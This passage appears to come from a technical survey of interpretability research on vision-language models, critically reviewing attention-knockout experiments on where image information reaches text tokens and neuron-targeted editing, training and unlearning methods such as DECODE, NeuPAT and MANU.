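Suppose a question token gives 50% of its attention to the image, 30% to the system prompt and 20% to the question. Blocking the image raises the last two shares to 60% and 40%, so the token loses the image vectors and also receives twice as much from the system prompt and the question.

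The disturbance is larger when the image gets more attention. Going by Wu and colleagues' figures for LLaVA-1.5, the remaining weights would grow about sixfold in the first two layers and less than twofold in the middle ones. Blocking therefore disturbs early layers most, even if the image tokens contribute nothing useful there. Setting the weights to zero after the softmax, instead of changing the scores before it, avoids this growth but reduces the total the token receives from attention.

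A drop in performance shows that the model depended on the blocked tokens in those layers, either for their content or as a place to put attention. If performance doesn't drop, information may still normally cross in those layers, because a later layer may supply the same information. A knockout also blocks only the direct route, so image information can still travel through other text tokens.

### Two drops in LLaVA-1.5

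Zhang and colleagues tested four LLaVA models and reported mainly on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers. They used six types of question from GQA, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal, and kept only questions the model answered correctly. They blocked the flow in nine neighbouring layers at a time.

| Blocked attention | Centre of the blocked layers | Change in the answer's probability |
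|---|---|---|
| Question to image | Layers 0–4 | Falls by about 60% on average |
| Question to image | Around layer 10 | Falls by about 21% on average for four question types, and by less for the other two |
| Last token to question | Middle layers | Falls by up to about 30% for questions that offer a choice of attributes |
| Last token to image | Any | Hardly changes, except slightly for questions about position |
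| Last token to itself | Any | Hardly changes |

Image content evidently reaches the last token through the question, not directly. To see which parts of the image mattered, the researchers separated the patches showing objects named in the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches accounted for most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches accounted for most of the second. They conclude that the lower layers give the question tokens general information about the whole image, and that the middle layers add details of the relevant objects. The combined information then moves to the last token.

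The evidence is stronger for the second stage than for the first. Patches without the named objects usually cover most of the picture, so blocking them frees much more attention than blocking the object patches, and this disturbance could cause the first drop. The second drop is harder to explain this way because it comes mainly from blocking the object patches, which are usually the smaller group.

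The layer numbers are approximate. A block centred on layer 4 extends to layer 8, and one centred on layer 10 starts at layer 6, so layers 6 to 8 contribute to both drops. For one question type, the researchers also tried blocks of one to 15 layers. They again saw two drops, which gradually merged as the blocks got wider.

The 60% is also a fall in probability, not accuracy, so an answer that falls from 0.9 to 0.36 may still be the model's most likely answer. The first drop was smaller in the 7-billion-parameter version.

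Information from images seems to reach the last token by a different route than information from text. When Zhang and colleagues gave Vicuna, the original language model, detailed captions in place of the image, information went directly from the captions to the last token in the lower layers. In the multimodal model, LLaVA-1.5, almost none went directly from the image. However, Vicuna had not been trained on images, so the difference could come from training instead of modality. Running the captions through LLaVA-1.5 would separate these two explanations.

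### Attention that has to go somewhere

When a token needs little from the tokens before it, much of its attention goes to attention sinks, which add almost nothing. If a knockout removes the sinks, the other tokens get larger weights and may add content that the layer would otherwise have left out.

Fan and colleagues argue that this is why early blocking hurts. They compared ordinary blocking with a version that redirects all the attention a text token gives to the image onto a single image token $k$:

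$$A'_{ik} = \sum_{v \in V} A_{iv}, \qquad A'_{iv} = 0 \ \text{ for every other image token } v.$$

Here $V$ is the set of image tokens. The image as a whole and the other tokens receive the same shares of attention as before, but 575 of the 576 image tokens can no longer pass information to the text. The table shows the GQA accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

| Layers changed | Attention to the image blocked | Attention redirected to one image token |
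|---|---|---|
| None | 61.95 | 61.95 |
| 1–2 | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 1–7 | 57.18 | 61.51 |
| 9–15 | 51.73 | 49.42 |

The same model scores about 39 on GQA without any image, so the image adds about 23 points. Blocking layers 1 to 7 removes 21% of that gain, but only 2% if one image token remains as an attention sink. In layers 9 to 15, blocking removes 45%, and redirecting attention to the one remaining token removes 55%. The early loss therefore comes mostly from disturbing the attention pattern, while the loss in the middle layers comes from missing image content.

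It made little difference which image token received the attention. In layers 1 and 2, four tokens at different positions gave scores between 61.55 and 61.98. But each token came from the right photograph, and the encoder had already mixed information between patches. Redirecting the attention to a token from an unrelated photograph would show whether the token's content matters.

This objection does not apply when the whole image is blocked, since no image token is left as a sink. When Fan and colleagues did this in layers 2 to 7, the average score over four benchmarks and both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 fell only from 72.6 to 72.1. Blocking the image in layer 1 alone lowered it to 65.2. They suggest that sinks in the system prompt can take over from layer 2 on. In one example, the image sinks held 5.3% of the attention, and removing them raised the share held by the system prompt's sinks by 5.1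 percentage points. The value vectors of image and text tokens differ much more in the first layer, which may be why that layer needs a sink among the image tokens.

Partial blocking in the first two layers did little harm either. The average stayed at 72.6 with the first half of the image tokens blocked and was 72.4 with the second half blocked. It fell to 71.5 when all but the 10% of image tokens with the most attention were blocked. Blocking only that 10% had almost no effect in any of four models.

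In layers 9 to 15, by contrast, blocking the top tenth cut GQA accuracy from 61.95 to 54.09, while blocking the bottom tenth lowered it only to 61.93. High attention is therefore a reasonable guide to useful content in this model's middle layers, but not in its first two.

Fan and colleagues go too far when they say that the shallow layers don't combine image and text in any meaningful way. Their appendix reports that interfering with layers 1 to 7 lowered the score on MME, a broad test of perception, from 1,507.6 to 1,411.2, and accuracy on TextVQA from 58.2 to 56.8. The GQA score in the same row, 61.5, matches the redirected version, so these losses presumably occurred even with a sink in place. They are small compared with the effect of interfering with layers 9 to 15, which lowered MME to 722.6, but they suggest that early layers pass on something that certain tasks need.

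The redirecting results come from the smaller LLaVA-1.5, where Zhang and colleagues also found a smaller first drop. Redirecting attention in the larger model with their questions and probability measure would show how much of the 60% comes from content.

### Blocking the route or skipping the processing

Palacios and colleagues ran attention knockouts alongside their layer-skipping experiments. Both block attention from text to image, so if skipping does more damage than the knockout alone, the difference comes from the processing of the image tokens.

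In LLaVA-1.5, knocking out attention from text to image and skipping layers had similar effects, so the layers that process the image are also the ones that pass it to the text. In the 4-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, however, knocking out this attention up to layer 12 hardly affected performance, while skipping layers 6 to 12 greatly reduced it. In those layers, the model processes the image tokens in ways it relies on later, before the text tokens need any information from them.

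This is good evidence that image information can stay in the image tokens for a stretch of the network. It is also evidence against treating LLaVA-1.5 as typical. OneVision has a different image encoder and language model, and its developers trained it on 85 million image-text pairs and 22 million instruction samples, compared with about 1.2 million examples for LLaVA-1.5. More training on images might lead a model to process them more before using them, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell.

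Palacios and colleagues found that skipping the first five layers did no harm on average. This conflicts with the results on sinks, where Fan and colleagues found serious harm from blocking layer 1 alone. The two groups share three benchmarks, so a difference in tasks can't easily explain the conflict, but a difference in how their code applies the mask might. Running both versions on the same questions would be an easy way to check.

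### Erasing the image at one layer

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, seem to support early crossing. They masked the image at one layer at a time in seven models and measured accuracy on six benchmarks. Masking it at certain shallow layers nearly destroyed performance, while masking it beyond layers 18 to 20 usually had little effect. They conclude that the models combine image and text mainly at a few specific layers in roughly the first half of the network.

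Their intervention, however, sets the vectors of all image tokens to zero at the chosen layer and leaves attention unchanged, so it isn't a knockout. How to interpret the result depends on whether image information returns in later layers, and the description of the method implies that it doesn't. Each layer passes its vectors on to the next, so once they are zero, later layers have no image information left to use.

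In a LLaMA-type model, a zero vector matches every earlier token equally well, so an erased image token spreads its attention evenly across them. The other erased tokens contribute nothing, but the system prompt contributes some of its text. From then on, the image positions contain traces of the system prompt and no information from the image.

Erasing the image at layer 3 is therefore much like showing it for only two layers. Performance collapses because the necessary information hasn't yet passed to the text, so the collapse doesn't show that this transfer happens at layer 3. If the important transfer happens in layers 9 to 15, erasing the image at any earlier layer should ruin the answer, and erasing it well after layer 15 should have little effect. Song and colleagues found roughly this pattern, so their results fit Fan and colleagues' account better than their own description suggests.

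A second drop in accuracy, at the late layers, fits this interpretation poorly. In LLaVA-1.5 and three other models, masking the image at a late layer, such as layer 29 of 32, lowered accuracy again. Song and colleagues call this a "review" of the image before the answer. But masking the image at layer 20 also removes it from layer 29, so it should lower accuracy at least as much.

Either the code restored the image vectors after the masked layer, or the zero vectors disturbed the late layers. The second explanation seems more likely. Fan and colleagues deleted the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 from its last seven layers (layer 26 onward), and GQA accuracy stayed at 61.91. The model therefore can't rely much on the image at layer 29, at least on that benchmark.

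Song and colleagues also read answers directly from intermediate layers of Qwen2.5-VL and got almost none right before layer 18. The image information may have arrived earlier, because a layer can contain the answer in a form that the output matrix can't yet turn into words. Palacios and colleagues found that in three other models, a simple classifier trained on the last token's vector reached about the full model's accuracy several layers before the output matrix gave the right answers.

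### When the image passes through a single token

The models in the experiments above all started as text models, and developers added image input later. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared four such models with Chameleon and Emu3, which trained on text and images from the start and can generate both. In each model, a special marker follows the image. The researchers blocked attention from the text either to that marker or to all the image tokens before it.

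| Model and task | Intact | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, VQAv2 questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, COCO captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, VQAv2 questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, COCO captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, VQAv2 questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

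In Chameleon, blocking one marker did more damage than blocking the whole image. Emu3 showed the same pattern for captions but not for questions. In LLaVA-OneVision, an older model than the one Palacios and colleagues studied, blocking the marker had little effect, but the image tokens were essential.

Models can guess many VQAv2 answers from the question alone, and those that Palacios and colleagues tested without an image scored around 0.40. A model that lost only the image information should therefore score well above zero. LLaVA-OneVision probably scored 0.00 because it stopped giving usable answers, so part of the loss again comes from disturbed attention.

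A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The researchers replaced the marker's vector with one from a picture of a different animal, for example a flamingo's with an owl's. The text could then attend to an ordinary vector that had the wrong content. In Chameleon, this made the new animal more likely than the original one in about 90% of cases, and in Emu3 in about 75%. In LLaVA-OneVision, the swap had no effect.

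Chameleon also shows that attention weights can be misleading. In its middle and final layers, the last image token received between 66% and 86% of the attention from text to the image, but that token's vector contained almost no information about which animal was in the picture. To measure this, the researchers found, for each picture, the 30 others with the most similar vectors at the same position and counted how many showed the same animal. For the marker, the share rose above 40% after the first few layers.

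The same measure can test whether information stays in its token set. In LLaVA-OneVision, the ordinary image tokens kept a share above 40% throughout the network. In Chameleon, they gradually lost information about the animal's identity after about layer 10, while the marker kept it. The marker is a special token under Huang and colleagues' labels, so in Chameleon the animal's identity moves from the image set to the special set.

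Serra and colleagues suggest three causes: training from scratch on both modalities, learning to generate images, and using an image encoder that captures local detail instead of meaning. Generating images isn't enough by itself, because two of the adapted models, Janus and VILA-U, also generate images but spread the information over many tokens. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples with the marker blocked brought performance without the marker close to normal, so the gate isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

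Llama-3.2-Vision-90B keeps the modalities apart more strictly. It never puts image tokens into the text sequence, and instead uses extra attention layers at regular intervals to let the text draw on the encoder's output. Palacios and colleagues switched off some of these extra layers. The model reached 103.5% of its full performance with only those between layers 10 and 65 active, and 39.5% with only the others. In this design too, image information matters most in the middle of the network.

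#### Reports of fusion in Gemma's first layers

*Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) reports "instant fusion" of text and vision at layers 1 and 2 of two small models, Gemma-3-4b and Gemma-4-E4B. To study bias, Shalankin printed a suggested rating, such as 8 out of 10, on 700 street photographs and found that it shifted models' ratings. To locate fusion, he compared each model's vectors for the photograph with and without the printed text, and counted a layer as fused if their cosine similarity was above 0.95.

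The printed rating is part of the picture, so both inputs are images with the same written prompt, and comparing them doesn't measure a flow between modalities. A high similarity means that the overlay has barely changed the vector, which could be because the model has hardly processed it by that layer. A classifier couldn't identify the printed number with over 95% accuracy until layer 6 in Gemma-4-E4B and layer 12 in Gemma-3-4b.

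Wybitul and colleagues found that pictures and words for the same concept share directions at layer 1 of Gemma 3. This doesn't show that information passes between image and text tokens that early either, because the two sets of tokens can represent a dog in similar ways without exchanging information. Blocking attention from text tokens to all but one image token in Gemma's first few layers, with the remaining token serving as an attention sink, would test whether the text tokens depend on the image that early.

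### How little has to cross

The layers in which text can do without the image differ from model to model.

| Model (layers) | Text can do without the image | Text needs the image | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Layers 2–7, and from layer 26 on | Mainly layers 9–15 | Fan and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B (40) | The last 20 layers | Some part of the first 20 | Zhang and colleagues |
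| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (36) | Up to about layer 12 | Some part of the later layers | Palacios and colleagues |

The model's dependence on image tokens fades gradually across the layers. When Fan and colleagues deleted the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B from layer 20 on, GQA accuracy fell to 59.13%, so the text tokens were still receiving useful information from them between layers 20 and 26.

The amount of information that has to cross between modalities can be very small. Fan and colleagues' pruning method keeps about ten image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and GQA accuracy fell only from 62.0 to 61.3. Deleting those tokens too, once they had stopped affecting the last token (at layer 24 on average), lowered it to 61.0. However, the encoder mixes information across patches, so ten tokens may hold more than ten patches' worth of the picture.

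The full method also limits attention to the image in the shallow layers. With this method, Qwen2-VL's score fell from 62.4 to 62.2 on GQA and from 76.9 to 74.4 on TextVQA. InternVL 2.5 lost more on GQA, falling from 63.6 to 58.8, so a few tokens are not enough for every model.

Longer answers depend more on direct attention to the image. In another test, Fan and colleagues let LLaVA-1.5-7B process the image and question normally, then blocked the words of its answer from attending to the image in every layer. Performance barely fell on GQA, where answers are usually a single word. On MM-Vet, which asks for longer answers, the overall score fell from 31.2 to 26.1, and the score for reading text in images fell from 23.9 to 13.5. To read out a licence plate, for example, a model may have to attend to the image again for each character.

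For models adapted from text models, these results support a limited version of Huang and colleagues' hypothesis. The image tokens keep their information, and only a little of it has to pass to the text, mostly in the middle layers, for the model to give a short answer. Chameleon is a clear exception.

However, the results don't justify scoring neurons as though the image and text tokens were separate. Knockouts show which image content the text tokens depend on, but those tokens may also carry image content they don't depend on, which could still activate a "text" neuron. A direct test would keep the question fixed, change the photograph, and record how much the activations on the question tokens change in each layer. Scoring the two sets separately is justified only in layers where those activations hardly change.

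## Editing and training neurons by modality

If some neurons serve mainly one modality, then changing the image neurons, for example, should alter how a model handles images but leave its text skills mostly intact. Researchers have tried targeting neurons by modality to correct facts, protect language skills during image training, and make models forget personal information.

Success at such a task doesn't prove that the neurons are modality-specific. Changing any one part of a network often does less damage to its other abilities than changing all of it, and a few dozen adjustable neurons may be enough to rewrite one answer, wherever they are. To rule out these explanations, a researcher has to repeat the procedure with the same number of random neurons from the same layers. Jin and colleagues made this comparison for their training method, NeuPAT. The papers on three similar methods, DECODE,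 MNAFT and MANU, don't report one.

### A corrected fact that reverts without the picture

Knowledge editing changes a few of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. Fu and colleagues tested it with invented corrections, such as a new common name for the plant *Abutilon theophrasti*. After an edit made with a picture and text together, a model could give the new answer when given the picture but the old one when asked in text alone.

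They attribute this to the small overlap between the neurons that contribute most to each answer. In InstructBLIP, the list of neurons for the picture and name together is nearly the same as the visual list, so editing those neurons would miss nearly all the text neurons. The separation is less complete in Qwen-VL, where the text and visual lists overlap by around 0.3.

One of their examples, a question about which country the Angora rabbit comes from, casts some doubt on what the lists contain. In InstructBLIP, the top neuron for the text version favours country names such as "England" and "Australia", but the top neuron for both versions with a picture favours "hole", "golf" and "course". It's hard to see why that neuron would hold knowledge about a rabbit. In LLaVA, the version with picture and name has the same top neuron as the text version, and that neuron favours "country" and "USA".

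### Editing both lists

DECODE edits the text and visual lists separately, using the top 20 neurons from each in InstructBLIP and the top 40 in LLaVA and Qwen-VL. For each neuron $n$ it learns a vector $z_n$ and adds it to the neuron's output vector, so that the neuron adds $H_{i,n}(u_n + z_n)$ to token $i$ instead of $H_{i,n}u_n$. One stage trains the vectors for the visual neurons on the picture question, and the other trains those for the text neurons on the text-only question. Each stage minimises

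$$-\log P'(o^* \mid X) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(P' \,\|\, P),$$

where $X$ is the question, $o^*$ is the new answer, and $P$ and $P'$ are the model's predictions before and after the edit. The first term rewards the new answer, and the second penalises other changes.

The table compares DECODE with four other methods. Reliability measures how often the model gives the new answer, and locality measures how closely its answers to unrelated questions match those from before the edit. Each cell gives the text-only score, then the score with a picture, both out of 100.

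| Method | InstructBLIP reliability | InstructBLIP locality | LLaVA reliability | LLaVA locality | Qwen-VL reliability | Qwen-VL locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98 / 99 | 32 / 21 | 100 / 100 | 21 / 20 | 98 / 99 | 1 / 7 |
| SERAC (external memory) | 28 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 27 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 28 / 100 | 96 / 98 |
| IKE (examples in the prompt) | 11 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 36 / 13 | 9 / 38 | 85 / 25 | 44 / 73 |
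| FiNE (neuron editing) | 68 / 86 | 40 / 49 | 93 / 97 | 28 / 34 | 80 / 92 | 19 / 18 |
| DECODE | 96 / 92 | 46 / 45 | 94 / 91 | 54 / 56 | 93 / 98 | 69 / 94 |

In all three models, DECODE has the highest average score across reliability, locality and a test with reworded questions. Its lead is large in Qwen-VL (88.6 against 72.9 for the next best method) but small in InstructBLIP (75.7 against 74.4). Its locality scores of around 50 in InstructBLIP and LLaVA mean that answers to unrelated questions changed a good deal.

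The baselines give mixed support to the idea of separate storage. SERAC reverts most, but it keeps corrections outside the model and uses a classifier to decide when they apply, so its failures are not evidence about the model's neurons. FiNE, the most relevant comparison, loses 18 points without the picture in InstructBLIP, 12 in Qwen-VL and only 4 in LLaVA. Fine-tuning hardly reverts, though it does a lot of damage elsewhere.

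Fu and colleagues describe the baselines as training on the multimodal question, whereas DECODE also trains on the text-only question. That extra training may explain some of DECODE's advantage on text. Training FiNE on both questions would show how much.

#### What happened after the first stage

The strongest evidence against separate storage comes from their own results for the individual stages.

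| Neurons edited so far | InstructBLIP, text only | InstructBLIP, with picture | LLaVA, text only | LLaVA, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 86.7 | 84.0 | 63.9 | 88.5 |
| Text | 88.7 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 25.8 |

Editing only InstructBLIP's visual neurons, using only the picture question, gave a text-only reliability of 86.7. This was slightly higher than the score with the picture, even though the lists of text and visual neurons hardly overlap. The edits transferred less well in LLaVA, particularly from text to picture.

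Editing neurons on one modality's list can also change answers in the other modality, because a neuron's contribution depends on its output vector as well as its activation. A "visual" neuron may be highly active on the text question but rank low on the text list because its output vector has little to do with the old answer. Once DECODE changes that vector, the neuron pushes the model towards the new answer wherever it is active. Short lists of top contributors therefore make the two routes look more separate than they are.

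Fu and colleagues also edited only the neurons for picture and name together and, in a separate test, the text and visual neurons as one set. Both approaches did worse on average than editing the text and visual neurons in turn. As with switching neurons off, a random control would have to use neurons about as active as the selected ones.

Selecting neurons by the answer word can also go wrong. For the fact that the common yellowthroat is a New World warbler, the top text neuron favoured "war", "Ward" and "Walker". It evidently responded to the spelling of "warbler", and the edit failed.

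### Protecting language skills during image training

Training a language model to use images often makes it worse at text tasks. NeuPAT, which Jin and colleagues published in August 2026, tries to prevent this by treating four groups of neurons differently. It freezes the neurons that are important only for text. It lets those important only for images change freely, along with a reserve of neurons important for neither. For the neurons important to both, it adds a penalty to the training loss:

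$$\sum_{n \,\in\, \text{shared}} \Big[\lambda_{\text{in}}\,\|W_{\text{in},n} - W^0_{\text{in},n}\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{out}}\big(1 - \cos(u_n, u_n^0)\big)\Big].$$

Here $W_{\text{in},n}$ stands for the neuron's input weights, and the superscript 0 marks values from before image training. The first part keeps each shared neuron responding to roughly the same things. The second keeps it pushing the residual stream in the same direction, but lets the length of its output vector change.

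Before image training, the text model Qwen3-4B averaged 48.99 on eleven language benchmarks. Ordinary image training lowered this average to 43.92, while training with NeuPAT left it at 49.06. The averages on five image benchmarks were nearly the same, at 60.98 with ordinary training and 61.05 with NeuPAT.

The language average hides some large changes on individual benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the score fell from 64.6 to 50.4 with ordinary training and to 56.4 with NeuPAT, so NeuPAT prevented less than half of the loss. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, NeuPAT raised the score from 47.8 to 53.9, which offsets most of its MATH-500 loss in the average.

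Other ways of limiting the damage scored lower on language. LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, averaged 45.8 on language and 58.1 on images. WINGS, which adds separate attention modules for images and text, scored 46.2 on language and had the highest image average, 62.2.

NeuPAT also worked with five other language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their language averages were 2.6 to 5.2 points higher than after ordinary training, and no more than about a point below those of the original models. Image averages hardly changed in four of the five. In Llama-3.1-8B the image average rose by 3.3 points, but nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, on which the model given ordinary training had scored unusually badly.

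#### Random groups of the same size

The random baseline uses the same group sizes but assigns neurons to the groups at random. The averages cover three language and three image benchmarks.

| Treatment of the neurons | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All change freely | 49.6 | 72.1 |
| Penalty on all | 53.3 | 70.8 |
| All frozen | 55.6 | 69.6 |
| Four random groups | 50.3 | 70.6 |
| NeuPAT's four groups | 54.4 | 72.7 |

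Assigning neurons to groups at random hardly protected language ability and also lowered the average score on image tasks. The benefit therefore depends on which neurons go into each group, not just on how many neurons training can change. No other neuron-based training result for images and text is as well supported.

The size of the language benefit is less certain. About 70% of the difference between random and selected groups comes from bAbI, a set of simple questions about short made-up stories, where random groups scored 1.9 and selected groups scored 10.7. The original model scored only 13.2. A model of this size can presumably follow such stories, so the benchmark may largely measure whether it answers in the expected form. The selected groups' advantage was only 2.3 points in school mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

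The text and image samples differed in subject as well as modality, so the comparison with random groups doesn't show that the selected neurons are separated by modality. A useful second control would be to sort neurons by two subjects within text and treat the resulting groups the same way.

The boundaries between the groups are also adjustable. Lowering NeuPAT's cut-off from 80% to 60% of the total score gave averages of 47.8 on language and 61.6 on images, while raising it to 90% gave 49.1 and 59.9. The cut-off trades language performance against image performance and doesn't mark a natural border between kinds of neuron.

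### Translating text in pictures, and forgetting

In *MNAFT*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to translate text in images. They scored each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the model's error, much as Lu and colleagues did for InstructBLIP. They classed neurons whose scores varied little between translation tasks as general and the rest as specific to particular languages, so they sorted neurons by language rather than modality. They then trained only the general neurons and those for the target language pair, in selected layers of both the image encoder and the language model. On Chinese product images, this gave a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) of 54.6, compared with 51.4 for training the whole model and 45.7 for LoRA. On one German-to-English set, LoRA did slightly better, with 38.4 against 38.0. Each test set had only 100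 items, and Li and colleagues used those same items to select the neurons. They argue that this can't bias the results because selection changes no weights. But the error used in the scores depends on the correct translations, so the selection could still favour neurons that suit those items.

In *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) removed neurons to make a model forget fictitious people whose profiles it had learned. Existing methods tended to remove an answer when the question came with a picture but leave it available in text. Their method, MANU, gives each neuron four scores by comparing its activations on inputs with and without pictures. It adds up the scores, divides the total for the profiles to forget by the total for those to keep, and removes the 2% of neurons with the highest ratios. When LLaVA-1.5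 had to forget a tenth of the profiles, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them fell from 49.2% to 38.4%, while accuracy on the other profiles fell only from 46.7% to 44.9%. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the unwanted answers wrong, gave 43.9% and 41.9%, respectively. Removing 10% of the neurons was far less selective, lowering accuracy by 14.3 points on the profiles to forget and 12.5 on the others.

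Three of MANU's four scores measure only how much a neuron's activity differs between inputs with and without a picture, so a neuron that stores a fact about someone and is equally active in both cases would score close to zero on all three. It's therefore unclear whether MANU finds the neurons that store the profiles or those needed to retrieve them. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier methods as using only inputs with pictures, so adding text-only questions to those methods might reduce the imbalance without selecting any neurons.

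### Units that text-only and multimodal models have in common

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (February 2026) reports a large overlap, whereas Fu and colleagues found a small one. The study compares text models solving written mathematics problems with vision-language models solving geometry problems that include diagrams. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B shared 4,703 important units, or 74.5% of the 6,312 units that were important in at least one model. In four other model pairs, the shared proportion ranged from 48.0% to 71.5%.

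The study counts single rows or columns of many weight matrices as units, so most of them are not neurons in the sense of *MINER*. The shared units are concentrated in the attention keys, which help determine how well two tokens match. A Qwen2.5 model of this size has only 512 key units per layer, or 14,336 in 28 layers. If all the important units were keys, two random sets of the same sizes would share about 24% of their combined total. The actual overlap is far higher, but it is less striking than it would be among several hundred thousand feed-forward neurons.

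Much of the remaining overlap probably exists because both Qwen models descend from the same text model, which suggests that training on images did not change the roles of many important units. The inputs also included each model's own written solution, so much of what the vision-language model processed was text.

Switching off the shared units reduced every score to zero in three vision-language models. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. Guessing would score well above zero on it, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Switching off random units from the same layers and matrices lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on that benchmark from 86.2 to 75.9, and on the visual mathematics benchmark MathVista from 48.8 to 36.4. The shared units are clearly essential, but apparently to the model as a whole rather than to multi-step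 inference in particular.

The researchers also edited these neurons, moving their weights in the vision-language model part of the way towards those of the text model, using a simplified version of the difference between the two. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MathVista score from 48.8 to 53.3, and the average gain across five models was 1.7 points. Perception scores did not fall. The researchers tried several formulas for combining the weights but reported no version that changed random neurons instead, so the gain could partly come from moving any set of weights towards a model that is better at mathematics.

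#### Separate recall, common inference

A model can use partly different neurons to recall a fact from an image than from text, and still use the same neurons to reason about it. Suppose a user asks whether the person in a photograph was born before 1950. The model has to identify the person, recall their year of birth and compare it with 1950. It could recall the year through different neurons when given a written name instead of a face, but use the same neurons for the comparison.

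The methods are also biased toward the results they produced. The contribution score depends on one answer word, so it picks up neurons tied to a single fact. A unit must pass the removal test on every problem, so a neuron that helps recall one person's birthday could never pass, while a unit needed for writing any answer would.

Neither study tests the other's claim, since one compares different inputs to a single model and the other compares different models. Researchers could make both measurements in the same feed-forward neurons by asking questions like the one about the birth year once with a photograph and once with a name. If recall is separate for the two modalities but inference is shared, the neurons that matter for producing the year should differ between the two versions, while those that matter for comparing it with 1950 should be largely the same.
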